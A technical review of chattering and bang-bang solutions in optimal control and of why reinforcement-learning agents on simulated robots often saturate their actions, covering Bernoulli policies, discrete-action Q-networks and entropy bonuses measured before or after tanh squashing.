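For the raft, the same calculation gives p₂ = us² as the crew row towards midstream. This has the same sign as u, so one stretch of full rowing can lead straight into the singular arc. The raft's action first appears in the second derivative of the switching function and the car's in the fourth, so their singular arcs are called first-order and second-order respectively. *Optimal multi-parameter control of trapped active matter* (2026) describes the same accumulation of switches where a system enters a second-order arc. *Finsler and sub-Finsler geodesics with chattering* (2025) shows that if the car has a fixed, long time to travel between two states, it reaches the spot by chattering, stands there, and leaves with the same pattern in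 reverse.

All this switching lowers the cost very little. For the 1-metre trip, the chattering plan has a cost of 0.7640, and the least-time plan, which switches only once, has a cost of 0.7667, about 0.35% more. Only 0.004% of the chattering plan's cost arises after the second switch. A controller that updates every 10 milliseconds could not carry out the whole plan, because the sixth stretch lasts only 4 milliseconds.

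Whether chattering occurs depends on how the objective weighs distance. Liberzon considers minimizing the integral of |x|^ν, which is the least-time problem at ν = 0 and Fuller's problem at ν = 2. The best control switches at most once for ν up to about 0.35 and chatters for larger ν.

### How common chattering is

At first, people regarded Fuller's example as a curiosity. Ivan Kupka later proved that, among problems with one action and a Hamiltonian linear in it, those with chattering solutions form an open set, so a sufficiently small change to the equations or the objective does not remove the chattering. If the car has a little friction, for example, its best control still switches infinitely many times. *Regularization of chattering phenomena via bounded variation controls* concludes that such behaviour is "rather typical".

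"Typical" here means robust. It doesn't mean that most problems chatter, because an open set can still be a small part of the whole. Robin and colleagues note that the known conditions for chattering hold more often as the number of state components grows, but do not guarantee in high dimensions that the chattering path is optimal. *Time-Optimal Trajectories of Generic Control-Affine Systems Have at Worst Iterated Fuller Singularities* (2017) proves a limit on how complicated the switching can be. Switches can pile up, those pile-ups can themselves pile up, and so on, but for almost all systems with one action, in a technical sense of "almost all", least-time paths have at most (n − 1)² such levels, where n is the number of state components.

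Examples of endless switching come from several fields. *Planar tilting maneuver of a spacecraft* (2015) shows that chattering occurs where the fastest way of tilting a spacecraft joins a singular arc. Christof (2025), in *A bang-bang solution with infinitely many switching points*, constructs an example for a diffusion process, such as heat flow, where the action is applied at the boundary and the target is a chosen final profile. Others had called the question difficult and open.

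Chattering also makes optimal controls harder to compute. When Robin and colleagues ran a standard optimizer on their quantum problem with 400 time steps, it returned an erratic, rapidly switching control. They warn that one could mistake the switching for a numerical fault, although it comes from the structure of the optimum. Far fewer time steps gave reasonably good controls.

### A penalty on total variation

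Caponigro and colleagues propose adding the control's total variation, the summed size of its changes, to the cost with a small weight ε. Each full switch between −1 and +1 adds 2 to the total variation, so a control with infinitely many full switches has infinite total variation, and any positive ε excludes it.

The convergence theorem assumes that the system can get from the target to any nearby state in an arbitrarily short time, along with some technical conditions. A best control then exists for every positive penalty weight. As the weight goes to zero, the cost of that control without the penalty approaches the lowest possible cost in the original problem. If the original problem has only one optimal path, the penalized paths approach it.

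If the original optimum has finite total variation V, the excess cost is at most εV, because otherwise the original optimum would also have the lower penalized cost. A chattering optimum has infinite total variation, but one can follow it for a few switches and then steer straight to the target. In Fuller's problem, each further switch adds 2 to the total variation and cuts the remaining cost by a factor of about 1,200, so a few switches are enough. Caponigro and colleagues prove that the excess cost falls almost in proportion to the weight ε when the switching intervals shrink geometrically, as they do in Fuller's problem.

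They test the method on a car that leaves the spot at 1 metre per second and has to return to rest there. The chattering optimum costs about 0.268, which gives the percentages in the last column:

| Weight ε | Total variation | Excess cost | Excess as share of optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0000001 | 5.10 | 0.000000016 | 0.000006% |
| 0.00001 | 3.36 | 0.0000053 | 0.002% |
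| 0.001 | 3.02 | 0.00029 | 0.11% |
| 0.01 | 1.49 | 0.0049 | 1.8% |

If the car stands still at the end, its action drops from a limit to zero, which adds 1 to the total variation. A total variation near 3 fits one full switch and a final drop, and one near 5 fits two full switches and a drop. Replacing infinitely many switches with about one raises the cost by roughly 0.1%. At a weight of 0.01, the total variation is below 2, so the action never goes from one limit to the other, and the cost rises by nearly 2%. Robot planners also use total variation. *Reachability-Augmented Dual Dynamic Programming for Optimal Path Parameterization* (2026) allows an objective that combines travel time, motor heat and the total variation of the torques.

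Caponigro and colleagues reject the more familiar penalty on the squared size of the action because it "does not prevent chattering". Both +1 and −1 square to 1, so a bang-bang control that runs for 2 seconds gets the same penalty whether it switches once or a thousand times.

Their remark is too strong for Fuller's car, however. A squared penalty on the action makes the best action a clipped multiple of p₂. Since p₂ changes at a limited rate, so does the action, and the action's total variation over a fixed time is finite. But a small weight on the penalty still permits very rapid switching.

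A total-variation penalty on the control does not always prevent infinitely many contacts with a limit on the state. In a problem studied by Robbins, the best path touches such a limit infinitely often although its control has finite total variation. For problems of this kind, Caponigro and colleagues penalize the number of contacts instead.

### Limiting how fast the action may change

An engineer can also forbid jumps outright by limiting the action's rate of change. For the car, the action is the acceleration and its rate of change is the *jerk*. The acceleration then becomes part of the state, because it can no longer change instantly, and the jerk becomes the new action:

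dx/dt = v, dv/dt = a, da/dt = j, with j between −J and +J

This system is linear in j, so in a least-time problem the abrupt switching moves from the acceleration to the jerk. Suppose the car must travel 1 metre from rest to rest with a jerk limit of 10 and its acceleration still kept between −1 and +1. The jerk is +10 for 0.1 seconds, zero for 0.85, −10 for 0.2, zero for 0.85, and +10 for 0.1. The trip takes 2.10 seconds, 5% longer than without the jerk limit.

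The acceleration now changes gradually instead of jumping, but it is still at a limit for 81% of the trip. Only a strict limit on the jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, keeps the acceleration from saturating. With a jerk limit of 1, the acceleration peaks at 0.79 and the trip takes 3.17 seconds, but the jerk is always at one of its own limits.

Robot planners use this model. *Think Fast* (2025), on robot arms that intercept projectiles, models each joint this way and computes least-time motions whose jerk is either at a limit or zero. The joint controllers can follow such motions accurately, so the planner doesn't need an exact model of the torques.

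### Chattering in longer chains

A *chain of integrators* of order n is a system whose position is the action integrated n times. The car with acceleration as its action has order two, and the jerk-limited car has order three. At order four the action is the *snap*, the rate of change of jerk, which engineers limit in high-precision equipment such as the stages that position silicon wafers. The bound of n − 1 switches holds for such a chain only when the state has no limits. Real machines have limits on speed, acceleration and jerk, and engineers have long assumed that the fastest motion under these limits is an S-shaped speed profile with as few switches as possible.

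*Chattering Phenomena in Time-Optimal Control for High-Order Chain-of-Integrator Systems* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves that chattering cannot occur up to order three but can at order four. With a speed limit and enough distance to cover, the fastest fourth-order motion chatters as it approaches top speed. The speed reaches its limit, dips slightly and returns infinitely many times before it settles. Each dip lasts about a sixth as long as the one before and contains two switches. At order four, only the speed limit causes chattering. Chattering is also possible at order five and above.

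The reason is that the acceleration is zero when the speed touches its limit, but the jerk may not be. In a third-order chain, the controller can set the jerk to zero at once and hold top speed, which is faster than dipping and returning. In a fourth-order chain, the jerk is part of the state and may not be zero yet, in which case the machine cannot hold its speed. On a long trip, the time lost is proportional to the accumulated shortfall of the speed below its limit. A plan that minimizes this shortfall arrives sooner than one that reaches top speed as early as possible. Wang and colleagues find that the minimizing solution is self-similar, like the solution to Fuller's problem.

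*Time-Optimal Switching Surfaces for Triple Integrator under Full Box Constraints* (2026) derives surfaces that determine when a third-order controller should switch, much as the switching curve does for the car, but its method has the same limit and does not extend to order four.

S-shaped profiles usually lose very little time. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the optimal motion takes 12.6645 units of time and the S-shaped one 12.6667, a difference of 0.017%. They suggest that the chattering went unnoticed for so long because the difference is so small. But the difference can grow without bound as the snap limit shrinks while the other limits stay fixed. Wang and colleagues also argue that machines can follow the chattering motion, because a controller with a finite update rate cuts it off after finitely many switches.

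In *Time-Optimal Elevator Control with Higher-Order State Constraints*, Karamzin, Zhukova and colleagues (2026) compute a fourth-order elevator trip that touches its speed limit three times, and a separate numerical optimizer finds a similar pattern. They conjecture, without proof, that infinitely many contacts occur only for exceptional start and end states. The conjecture is hard to reconcile with the theorem of Wang and colleagues, which covers every sufficiently long trip of the kind they study.

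Karamzin and colleagues also argue that a fastest path can stay at a limit for more than an instant only for exceptional start and end states. The car is a counterexample. With a speed limit of 1 metre per second and 10 metres to cover, it accelerates for 1 second, cruises at the limit for 9 seconds and brakes for 1 second. It cruises on every trip longer than 1 metre that starts and ends at rest.

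## Simulated robots that need only their extreme actions

Reinforcement learning agents often push their motors to the limits. To investigate why, Seyde and colleagues tested how much performance an agent loses when it can use only those extreme actions.

"Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?" replaces the usual Gaussian policy with a *Bernoulli policy*, which can choose only the minimum or maximum of each action component. For each motor, the network outputs the probability of applying full positive torque. If that probability is 0.8, the agent applies full negative torque with probability 0.2. A robot with 12 motors therefore has 4,096 possible actions at each step, all of which run every motor at full torque.

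They made this change in four algorithms that learn in different ways. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) improves the policy in small steps, using only data from the current policy. SAC (Soft Actor-Critic) reuses old data and adds a bonus for randomness. MPO (Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimization) also reuses old data, and shifts the policy towards actions with a high estimated value. DreamerV2 learns a model of the environment from images and trains the policy inside that model. Most of the detailed experiments use MPO, because it can train a Bernoulli policy without the biased gradient estimates that SAC needs.

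The tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated machines that includes a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot, a humanoid and a dog. Six of the eight tasks have no penalty for effort. The other two, swinging up a pole on a cart and walking with the humanoid, penalize the square of the action.

### Returns and action distributions

On most tasks, the Bernoulli agents earned about as much reward as the Gaussian ones. They fell short most clearly on the *cartpole* task, in which a cart on a rail has to swing a hinged pole upright and balance it. The Bernoulli agent did both, but it could balance the pole only by pushing left and right at full force, so it was still penalized for effort at every step.

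Two other poor results for Bernoulli policies seem to have more to do with training than with the value of moderate actions. With SAC, the Bernoulli policies did worse on the cartpole tasks because they converged too early. SAC trains towards a target level of randomness, and the scale of that target differs between discrete and continuous actions. With DreamerV2, the Bernoulli policy did poorly on a task in which a finger spins an object, but the Gaussian policy also had difficulty.

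Seyde and colleagues also recorded which actions the trained MPO agents took over 1,000 steps. On the finger, walker and quadruped tasks, the Gaussian agents mostly chose actions near the limits, although they could choose any action in the range. On the cartpole task, the Gaussian agent used extreme actions to swing the pole up and actions near zero to balance it.

With a squared action cost, the best action is φ/(2w) clipped to the limits, and this rule can produce both phases of the cartpole's behaviour. During the swing-up, a push has a large effect on future reward, so φ is large and the action reaches a limit. Near the top, φ is small, so the best action is small too.

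### Copying a trained agent

A Bernoulli policy might match a Gaussian one because it can express equally good behaviour. Alternatively, the behaviour it can express might be worse, but its large actions might compensate by taking the robot to more states during training, which helps it find good behaviour.

To separate these explanations, Seyde and colleagues trained students to copy a finished Gaussian agent, so the students did not have to discover good behaviour themselves. Each student acted in the simulator and learned to do what the teacher would have done in the same state. One student was Gaussian. The other was Bernoulli and learned from a version of the teacher's actions that had been converted into extremes. The two students performed about equally well on all the tasks except the humanoid. This suggests that the teacher's moderate actions were not important on the other tasks.

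The humanoid's reward penalizes effort, and its Gaussian agents used extreme actions on some joints but not others, in a pattern that differed between training runs. The failed copy suggests that the teacher's gait relied on moderate actions, but a humanoid may be able to walk without them. A later agent with only three options per joint learned the humanoid tasks about as well as leading continuous methods.

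### Robustness and the body as a filter

Noise and delays can disrupt a bang-bang controller, so Seyde and colleagues tested the robustness of their Bernoulli and Gaussian agents in two ways. They first trained both kinds of agent on cartpoles, walkers and quadrupeds with altered masses, limb lengths, friction or damping, and found similar returns. They then took agents trained under ideal conditions and disturbed them without retraining. The disturbances included sensor noise, readings that froze or dropped to zero for five steps, a six-step delay, and a control frequency reduced to between a tenth and a quarter of normal. Both kinds of agent again did about equally well relative to their undisturbed scores.

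Their explanation is that a robot's body may act as a *low-pass filter*, which passes on slow changes in its input and smooths out fast ones. The car from the parking problem shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the car has stopped on its spot but can still use only full thrust (+1) and full braking (−1), in steps of 0.02 seconds. If it repeats the pattern +1, −1, −1, +1 indefinitely, it moves back and forth by only 0.4 millimetres.

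Filtering also lets a Bernoulli agent approximate intermediate actions. If it pushes forward 65% of the time and backward 35%, the average push is 0.3, and a heavy body responds mainly to the average. Good returns from extreme actions are therefore weak evidence that the best action is extreme. For the raft in the previous section, the only optimal control was not to row, but a crew that always rowed at full speed could come within 0.1% of the best time.

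These robustness tests measure only the return. The simulated motors do not wear out, so the tests do not show whether a real machine would survive the same switching.

### What action penalties change

Seyde and colleagues next changed the rewards to see what would move Gaussian agents away from the action limits. They began with a pendulum swing-up task. Without an action penalty, the Gaussian and Bernoulli agents both learned something close to the optimal rule, and the Bernoulli agent learned it faster. With a squared penalty, the Gaussian agent got more reward, because the Bernoulli agent kept applying full torque, and being penalized for it, after the pendulum was upright. With an absolute-value penalty, the optimal control is bang-off-bang (full torque in either direction or none), but an agent limited to those three actions learned much more slowly than the Gaussian agent, even though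 it had every action the optimal solution needs.

On the walker and the quadruped, they tried a squared penalty on the action, a squared penalty on its change since the previous step, and both together. Because the penalty on changes makes the reward depend on the previous action, they added that action to the agent's observations. The penalties made the Gaussian agents' actions smaller and smoother, but the agents became only slightly more robust to the disturbances.

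Seyde and colleagues describe the gait the walker learned under the penalty as an alternative optimum, with nearly the same performance as before on the original reward. This is direct evidence that the walker did not need its extreme actions. The quadruped, however, earned less of the original reward when it used smaller actions.

Penalties can also stop an agent from learning the task at all. Seyde and colleagues made versions of the cartpole, walker and quadruped tasks with *sparse* rewards, which are zero until the agent is doing fairly well. They subtracted half the average squared action from the reward at each step. The Bernoulli agents solved all three tasks, but the Gaussian and bang-off-bang agents learned to save effort instead of looking for the reward, and ended with returns of about zero.

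The difference comes from how the penalty is calculated. Every component of a Bernoulli agent's action has a squared size of 1, so the agent loses 0.5 points per step whatever it does. The penalty lowers all its returns by the same amount and can't influence its choices. A Gaussian agent that has not yet found any reward can always improve its return by taking smaller actions, and it does best by doing nothing.

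Extreme actions also help exploration when there is no penalty. If an agent draws each move independently at random, its typical distance from the start is proportional to the root-mean-square size of its moves. That size is 1 for a choice between the two extremes, 0.82 if zero is an equally likely third option, and 0.58 for a uniform draw from the whole range. In the experiments with a point moving around a plane, the Bernoulli agent covered the largest area, but its extreme actions also made it hard to stay in the best place once it got there.

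### From continuous time to time steps

Seyde and colleagues use the maximum principle to explain why agents come to favor extreme actions. The explanation is plausible but only partly applies to these agents. Even in continuous time, it requires that the switching function not stay at zero. The condition they cite for this covers controllable linear systems, and a walking robot is not linear. A learning agent also acts in discrete steps and must estimate the value of its actions from experience.

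Time steps can make a moderate action optimal where the best continuous-time action is at a limit. Suppose the car only has to lose its velocity v, and the penalty for each step of length h is the square of the velocity at the end of that step. In continuous time, the best control is full braking until v is zero. But full braking for a whole step changes the velocity by h, so it overshoots zero if the car is moving slower than that. The best action is then −v/h, clipped to the limits. This action is moderate only at speeds below 0.02 metres per second with steps of 0.02 seconds, but at any speed below 0.4 metres per second with steps of 0.4 seconds.

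The simulated robots act 40 to 100 times per second. The example suggests that the continuous theory is a good approximation at such short time steps, because the range of speeds that require a moderate action shrinks in proportion to the step.

Some researchers now build this approximation into their training methods. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) train networks to find the states from which a controller can keep a system safe against the worst possible disturbance. For each action component, they simulate one step at the upper limit and one at the lower limit, compare the estimated values of the two resulting states, and train the policy to choose the better limit. For short steps, the sign of the difference between the two values approximates the sign of the switching function. Their method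 handled problems with up to 80 dimensions, and a policy trained with it avoided collisions when controlling a physical model car.

Feng and colleagues describe the continuous-time optimum as "strictly bang-bang", but the maximum principle doesn't determine the action when the switching function is zero, and their formula assigns one of the limits there. They reduce the harm by giving less weight to training examples in which the two limits lead to nearly equal values. Comparing only the limits still can't show that an action between them would be better. If the slow car has a velocity of 0.01 and steps of 0.02 seconds, full braking is the better of the two limits, but half braking would stop the car exactly.

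How often a trained agent saturates its actions depends on the learning method as well as the task, which is another reason not to infer the optimal control from those actions. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the share of action components above 0.95 in size for two methods. For a humanoid in a U-shaped maze, the share was 0.7% with the first method and 92.3% with the second. For a four-legged "ant" in its hardest maze, the shares were 60.7% and 35.5%. The two methods may not have solved the mazes equally well, so these figures don't show which share is better. *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (2026) traces some of the saturation to the way the policy represents and explores its actions.

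### Q-learning with two or three actions per motor

If a few actions per motor are enough, an agent can use a simpler algorithm called *Q-learning*, which estimates the return that would follow each possible action and takes the action with the highest estimate. Q-learning needs no separate policy network, but it needs a list of actions to compare. With three options for each of a humanoid's 21 joints, the list has about 10 billion entries.

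In *Solving Continuous Control via Q-learning*, Seyde, Werner and colleagues (2022) avoid the long list with *Decoupled Q-Networks*, a method that estimates a value for each motor's options separately, based on the state of the whole robot, and averages over the motors. The humanoid then needs only 63 estimates, and the agent can pick each motor's best option on its own. With three options per motor (full torque in either direction, or zero), the method performed about as well as two leading continuous methods, even on a simulated dog with 38 action components. A version that learned from images with two options per motor was also competitive on several tasks, but lost some performance on the humanoid.

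Separate estimates for each motor can't fully represent cases where one motor's best action depends on what another is doing at that moment. In a test game, two players do well if they choose the same extreme action and badly if they choose opposite ones. When the penalty for a mismatch was high, the method didn't reliably solve a one-step version. It did solve a 1,000-step version in which the actions were accelerations, because both players could see the current velocities, which changed slowly enough for them to follow, and use them to settle on a direction.

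There is also a mathematical reason the separation can work. If the next state is linear in the action, and the value of a state is roughly linear over the small range the robot can reach in one step, then the value of an action is a sum with one term per motor. Each motor's choice is then independent of the others, and the switching-function argument applies approximately to each motor for a single time step. Seyde, Werner and colleagues call these assumptions strong and offer them only as intuition.

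Decoupled Q-Networks also did well on the tasks tested with 21 options per motor. So the experiments show that the finer options were not necessary for a good return, but not that coarse actions lead to better final behaviour than fine ones.

### Where finer actions pay

How fine the actions need to be depends partly on what they control. In most of these tasks, the action is a torque or a force, which affects position only after being integrated twice, and this smooths out rapid switching. The stopped car moved by 0.4 millimetres when its acceleration alternated between the limits. If its action were a velocity of +1 or −1 metres per second, each 0.02-second step would move it by 2 centimetres, 50 times as far. If the action set a target position, the target would not be smoothed at all. Seyde, Werner and colleagues used 31 options per joint for a simulated four-legged robot whose actions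 are target angles for its leg joints.

*Growing Q-Networks* (Seyde, Werner and colleagues, 2024) tests coarse and fine sets of actions on a simulated robot arm whose actions are velocities. An agent that began with two options per action component did badly until it received finer ones. Another agent started with 9 options and ended with 65. It did better than an agent that stayed at 9, and on average it was competitive with a continuous method.

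The growing agent starts with a coarse set of actions and adds values between the existing ones during training, for example going from 2 options to 3, 5 and 9. One version adds them on a fixed schedule, and another adds them when returns stop improving. The aim is to explore broadly with extreme actions early in training and still end with smooth control.

*Growing Q-Networks* also shows that finer actions help when the reward penalizes effort. Its penalty is 0.1 or 0.5 times the *sum* of the squared actions, whereas the sparse-reward experiments of 2021 used an average. A humanoid with 21 motors at full torque therefore loses 2.1 points per step at the lower weight and 10.5 at the higher one, while the task reward is at most 1 point per step. An agent that can only apply full torque can't get a positive return, however well it walks.

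Agents that grew from 2 to 9 options ended with higher returns than agents that stayed at 2, and they explored better than agents that started with all 9. A larger penalty made the growing agents' actions noticeably smoother and reduced the original reward only slightly. On the tasks compared, their actions were at least as smooth as those of the continuous method D4PG, which failed to learn the humanoid tasks under this penalty.

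Discrete actions can also make training easier for reasons unrelated to the action limits. In *RN-D*, Bian, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained PPO agents that choose among 41 evenly spaced values for each action component. These agents outperformed Gaussian agents with the same network design on walking and manipulation tasks. One reason is that discrete actions limit the noise in the training signal. As a Gaussian policy narrows, the variance of its gradient with respect to the mean grows as the inverse square of the standard deviation, so a standard deviation ten times smaller gives a hundred times the variance. The corresponding variance for a discrete policy has a fixed upper bound.

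Bian and colleagues then kept the 41 values but trained the agent with the Gaussian formula, and most of the improvement disappeared. This suggests that a Bernoulli policy may have made up for its missing actions by being easier to train, which would be another partial explanation for the 2021 results. Returns were often stable between 11 and 101 values and often fell when there were very many.

Fine discrete actions can also be precise. In *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?*, Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) studied robots that learn from demonstrations instead of rewards, with 512 values per action component. Rounding to the middle of the nearest interval then changes an action by at most about 0.1% of its range. The discrete policies matched or beat the continuous ones in task success. Their main weakness was that they chose values for different components and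 moments independently, so the choices could be incompatible. On one set of simulated tasks, a technique that sharpens the policy's preferences raised the success rate of the simplest discrete policy from 27.1% to 49.2%, close to the best continuous policy's 52.7%.

### Choosing which actions to add

A growing agent might do better still if it added fine actions only where they are useful. Nooranbakht, Basiri Azad and Bödecker tested this idea in *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (October 2026). Their agent starts with three options per motor: the two limits and the middle. It then adds neighbours to options with a high estimated value and removes options with a low one, keeping at most nine. The table gives the mean returns after a million steps, with the standard deviation across training runs.

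| Task | Bernoulli policy with MPO (2 options) | Growing Q-Networks (2 to 9) | Selective version (3 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 648 ± 244 | 603 ± 14 | 788 ± 37 |
| Fish Swim | 485 ± 136 | 561 ± 19 | 715 ± 17 |
| Hopper Hop | 203 ± 30 | 174 ± 55 | 257 ± 11 |
| Quadruped Walk | 812 ± 199 | 739 ± 208 | 924 ± 10 |
| Reacher Easy | 959 ± 17 | 966 ± 4 | 962 ± 12 |
| Reacher Hard | 943 ± 17 | 953 ± 4 | 951 ± 16 |
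| Walker Run | 738 ± 5 | 585 ± 11 | 713 ± 13 |
| Walker Walk | 967 ± 2 | 948 ± 2 | 957 ± 3 |

The agent with only two options still had the highest returns on both walker tasks. On the cheetah and quadruped tasks, its returns varied widely between training runs, so unreliable training may explain much of its shortfall there. The selective agent also had an advantage over Growing Q-Networks unrelated to its choice of actions, because it updated its network after every step, while Growing Q-Networks did so only after every eighth.

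Nooranbakht and colleagues found that selecting options made no difference. The rule for adding options accepted every candidate, so the agent grew as it would have without selection. Switching off the removal of options changed the mean return by at most 1.1%. Starting with a coarse set of options did help. Agents that had all nine options from the beginning did about as well on average on two of four tasks, but some of their training runs failed on the quadruped and Walker Run, and their mean return on the quadruped was 818 instead of 927.

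The selection rule failed because the estimated values of a motor's nine options typically differed by only 0.5% to 2.9%. The choice of action can still matter a lot, because the agent averaged each option's value over many states before comparing them. If full torque forward is much better in half of the states and full torque backward is much better in the other half, the two averages come out equal. Nooranbakht and colleagues suggest that differences between states hide the differences between options, and they propose a rule based on each option's advantage over the others. They did not test an agent that keeps its three initial options throughout, so their results don't show whether the six finer options improved the returns.

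## An 80-muscle leg and a learned parking controller: saturation caused by the training method

An agent can saturate its actions even when doing so doesn't help with the task. If a Gaussian policy has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, clipping its actions to the range from −1 to 1 puts about 62% of them at a limit. This share doesn't depend on the reward, so it would be the same even if the best action were always zero. With a standard deviation of 4, the share is about 80%, and with 0.5 it is about 5%.

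A mean far outside the action range has the same effect. With a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, practically every action is at the upper limit, even though the policy is barely random. The share of actions near the limits is therefore not enough on its own to distinguish these two cases.

### The range and the starting spread

Before training begins, someone has to choose the range of actions and the initial spread of the policy. In *Getting SAC to Work on a Massive Parallel Simulator*, Raffin (2025) investigated why PPO could teach a simulated four-legged robot to walk and SAC could not. The software allowed actions from −100 to 100, and an action of 100 commanded a joint to turn 1,432 degrees from its resting angle.

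This did not hurt PPO's training, because PPO drew its actions from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, so nearly all its first actions were between −3 and 3. Even after training, it used less than 5% of the range. SAC squashes its draws with tanh and scales them to fill the whole range. If it started from the same Gaussian, half of its first actions would exceed 58 in size, a turn of over 800 degrees. With SAC, the robots thrashed about and learned nothing. They learned to walk after Raffin cut the range to 3% of its original width, used a network like PPO's and reduced the early exploration.

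Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, calculate the action range from the robot's joint limits and start SAC with a standard deviation of 0.15 instead of 1. After tanh squashing, a centred Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 puts 14% of actions within 5% of a limit, while one with 0.15 puts almost none there. With these settings and two changes to how it estimates future reward, SAC matched PPO on seven walking robots.

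PPO has trouble with narrow action ranges instead. Raffin notes that common versions of PPO oversample the action limits when the limits are smaller than about 4, because they clip actions drawn from a Gaussian whose standard deviation starts at 1.

### An agent that walks with 80 saturated muscles

After training, the mean and the spread both reflect what the agent has learned, so it is harder to tell where the saturation comes from. In *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (August 2026), Yiyang He, Zhichun Zhou and colleagues investigate this for MyoLeg, a simulated human skeleton that walks with 80 muscles. Each muscle takes a command between 0 and 1, 250 times per second. The reward measures how closely the skeleton follows a recording of a person walking and does not penalize effort. A PPO agent with a clipped Gaussian policy earned 12,389 points out of a possible 17,000, but 89.07% of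 its commands were within 5% of a limit.

Most of the agent's commands stayed near a limit even when the researchers changed how the muscles responded. A muscle's activation lags behind its command and rises and falls at different speeds, so a controller might send extreme commands to get a quicker response. But 87.38% of commands were still near a limit when the researchers bypassed the lag, and 88.73% were when they kept the lag and made the two speeds equal. An agent that moved the same skeleton with 14 motors had only about 10% of its commands near a limit, though the motors differ from the muscles in number and range as well as in physics.

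They also trained an agent with a *Beta policy*, which draws each action from a Beta distribution. Two parameters set the distribution's shape, and it covers only a bounded interval, so no draw needs clipping. With the same muscles and range, 15.28% of the Beta agent's commands were near a limit, and its return was 13,698. The task therefore did not require the Gaussian agent's saturation.

The higher return may come from other advantages of Beta policies rather than from their more moderate commands. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) compares Beta and Gaussian policies on a problem whose action limits are deliberately too wide to matter. The Beta policy still helped, because the probabilities it gives to unusual actions change less abruptly during training. On a simulated humanoid, it doubled the return after a million steps. Petrazzini and Antonelo (2021),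 in *Proximal Policy Optimization with Continuous Bounded Action Space via the Beta Distribution*, instead credit the removal of the bias caused by fitting an unbounded distribution to a bounded range. Their Beta agent had a 63% higher success rate than a Gaussian one in a car-racing game.

### Separating the mean from the spread

To find out whether the Gaussian agent's mean or its spread was responsible, He and colleagues changed one part of the policy at a time and recalculated the share of commands near a limit for the states the agent had visited.

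| Mean | Spread | Commands near a limit |
|---|---|---|
| As learned | As learned | 89.07% |
| As learned | Zero | 83.83% |
| Centred at 0.5 | As learned | 77.51% |

Either the spread or the off-centre mean is enough by itself to saturate most of the commands, so removing the spread lowers the share of saturated commands by only 5 percentage points, and centring the mean lowers it by only 12. Doing both would lower it to zero. The mean was outside the range from 0 to 1 in 82% of cases, and the typical standard deviation was about 2.2, more than twice the width of the range.

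The effects of the two causes are therefore not additive, and removing one can even increase saturation. For example, a single action with limits of ±1, a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 is at a limit 86% of the time. Centring the mean reduces this to 62%, but removing the spread instead raises it to 100%, because only the randomness brought the action inside the range.

The recalculation holds the states fixed because a changed policy would take the skeleton through different ones. It therefore describes the trained policy and can't predict how well the skeleton would walk with part of that policy removed.

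### Entropy before and after squashing

PPO often trains with an *entropy bonus*, which keeps the policy from settling on one action too early. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. Let u be the action drawn from the Gaussian, before anything brings it into range. With mean μ and standard deviation σ, its entropy is:

H(u) = log σ + ½ log(2πe)

The mean does not appear in the formula for H(u), because sliding a bell curve sideways does not change its width. A bonus for H(u) therefore has no direct effect on the mean, however far outside the range the mean lies. The derivative of H(u) with respect to log σ is 1 at every value of σ, so the bonus keeps pushing the policy to widen with the same strength, however wide it already is.

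This makes little sense for a bounded action. Raising the standard deviation from 2 to 4 always raises H(u) by 0.69. But if the action is clipped to ±1, the extra width only moves more of the draws to the limits, and in the extreme the action is either −1 or +1 with equal probability.

The alternative is to measure the entropy of the action that the agent actually executes. For a = tanh u, a short interval of u shrinks by the factor da/du = 1 − tanh²u, and the probability density rises to match. Taking logarithms and averaging gives:

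H(a) = H(u) + E[log(1 − tanh²u)]

where E is the average over draws. The logarithm has the derivative −2 tanh u, and moving the mean moves every draw by the same amount. Therefore:

dH(a)/dμ = −2 E[tanh u]

If the mean is positive, tanh u is positive on average, so lowering the mean raises the entropy. The reverse holds if the mean is negative, so the bonus now pulls the mean towards zero from both sides. With very little spread, the derivative of the entropy with respect to the mean is −1.81 at a mean of 1.5 and −2.00 at a mean of 5, so the pull does not weaken as the mean moves away from zero. The muscle commands run from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1, but this rescaling only adds a constant to the entropy.

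The effect on the spread changes too:

dH(a)/d log σ = 1 − 2σ² E[1 − tanh²u]

For a mean of zero, this is positive when σ is small, zero at about 0.87 and negative beyond that, so the bonus favours a moderate width. At 0.87, about 9% of actions fall in the outermost 5% of the range at either end. This is close to the 10% for a uniform distribution, which has the highest entropy possible for a bounded action.

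### What the change did to the muscles

To test this reasoning, He and colleagues replaced clipping with tanh squashing and trained three versions of the MyoLeg agent. One had a bonus for entropy measured before squashing, one had no bonus, and one had a bonus for entropy measured after squashing. Each version had three training runs of 145 million steps. The table gives the averages, with the shares calculated as before.

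| Entropy bonus | Typical σ | Near a limit | With spread removed | With mean centred | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before squashing | 2.42 | 71.42% | 60.72% | 51.80% | 13,829 |
| None | 0.50 | 29.76% | 25.67% | 1.53% | 16,011 |
| After squashing | 0.56 | 18.83% | 11.62% | 2.43% | 15,539 |

The usual bonus caused much of the saturation. Dropping it cut saturation by more than half and raised the return by 16%. The agent without a bonus was the least random of the three, but it had more commands near a limit than the agent with the bonus after squashing, because its means were further out.

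Part of the remaining 30% may reflect what the task rewards. The reward-driven part of the updates pushed the mean outward only weakly, and the strength of the push differed between versions. The bonus after squashing pulled the mean steadily inward with similar strength, and the return was 3% lower. The experiment can't show how many extreme commands the best possible gait would use.

All three agents relied on their own randomness. When the spread was set to zero during a new walk, their returns fell to 899, 9,154 and 5,001, in the order of the table.

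The researchers repeated the comparison on Dog-Stand, in which a simulated dog with 38 action components has to stand, using a separately written version of PPO. The shares near a limit were 45.57%, 23.64% and 5.26%. The order was the same in every training run, for margins from 1% to 10%. The means were also in the same order when all the policies faced the same set of states, so differences in the states the dogs reached do not explain the order.

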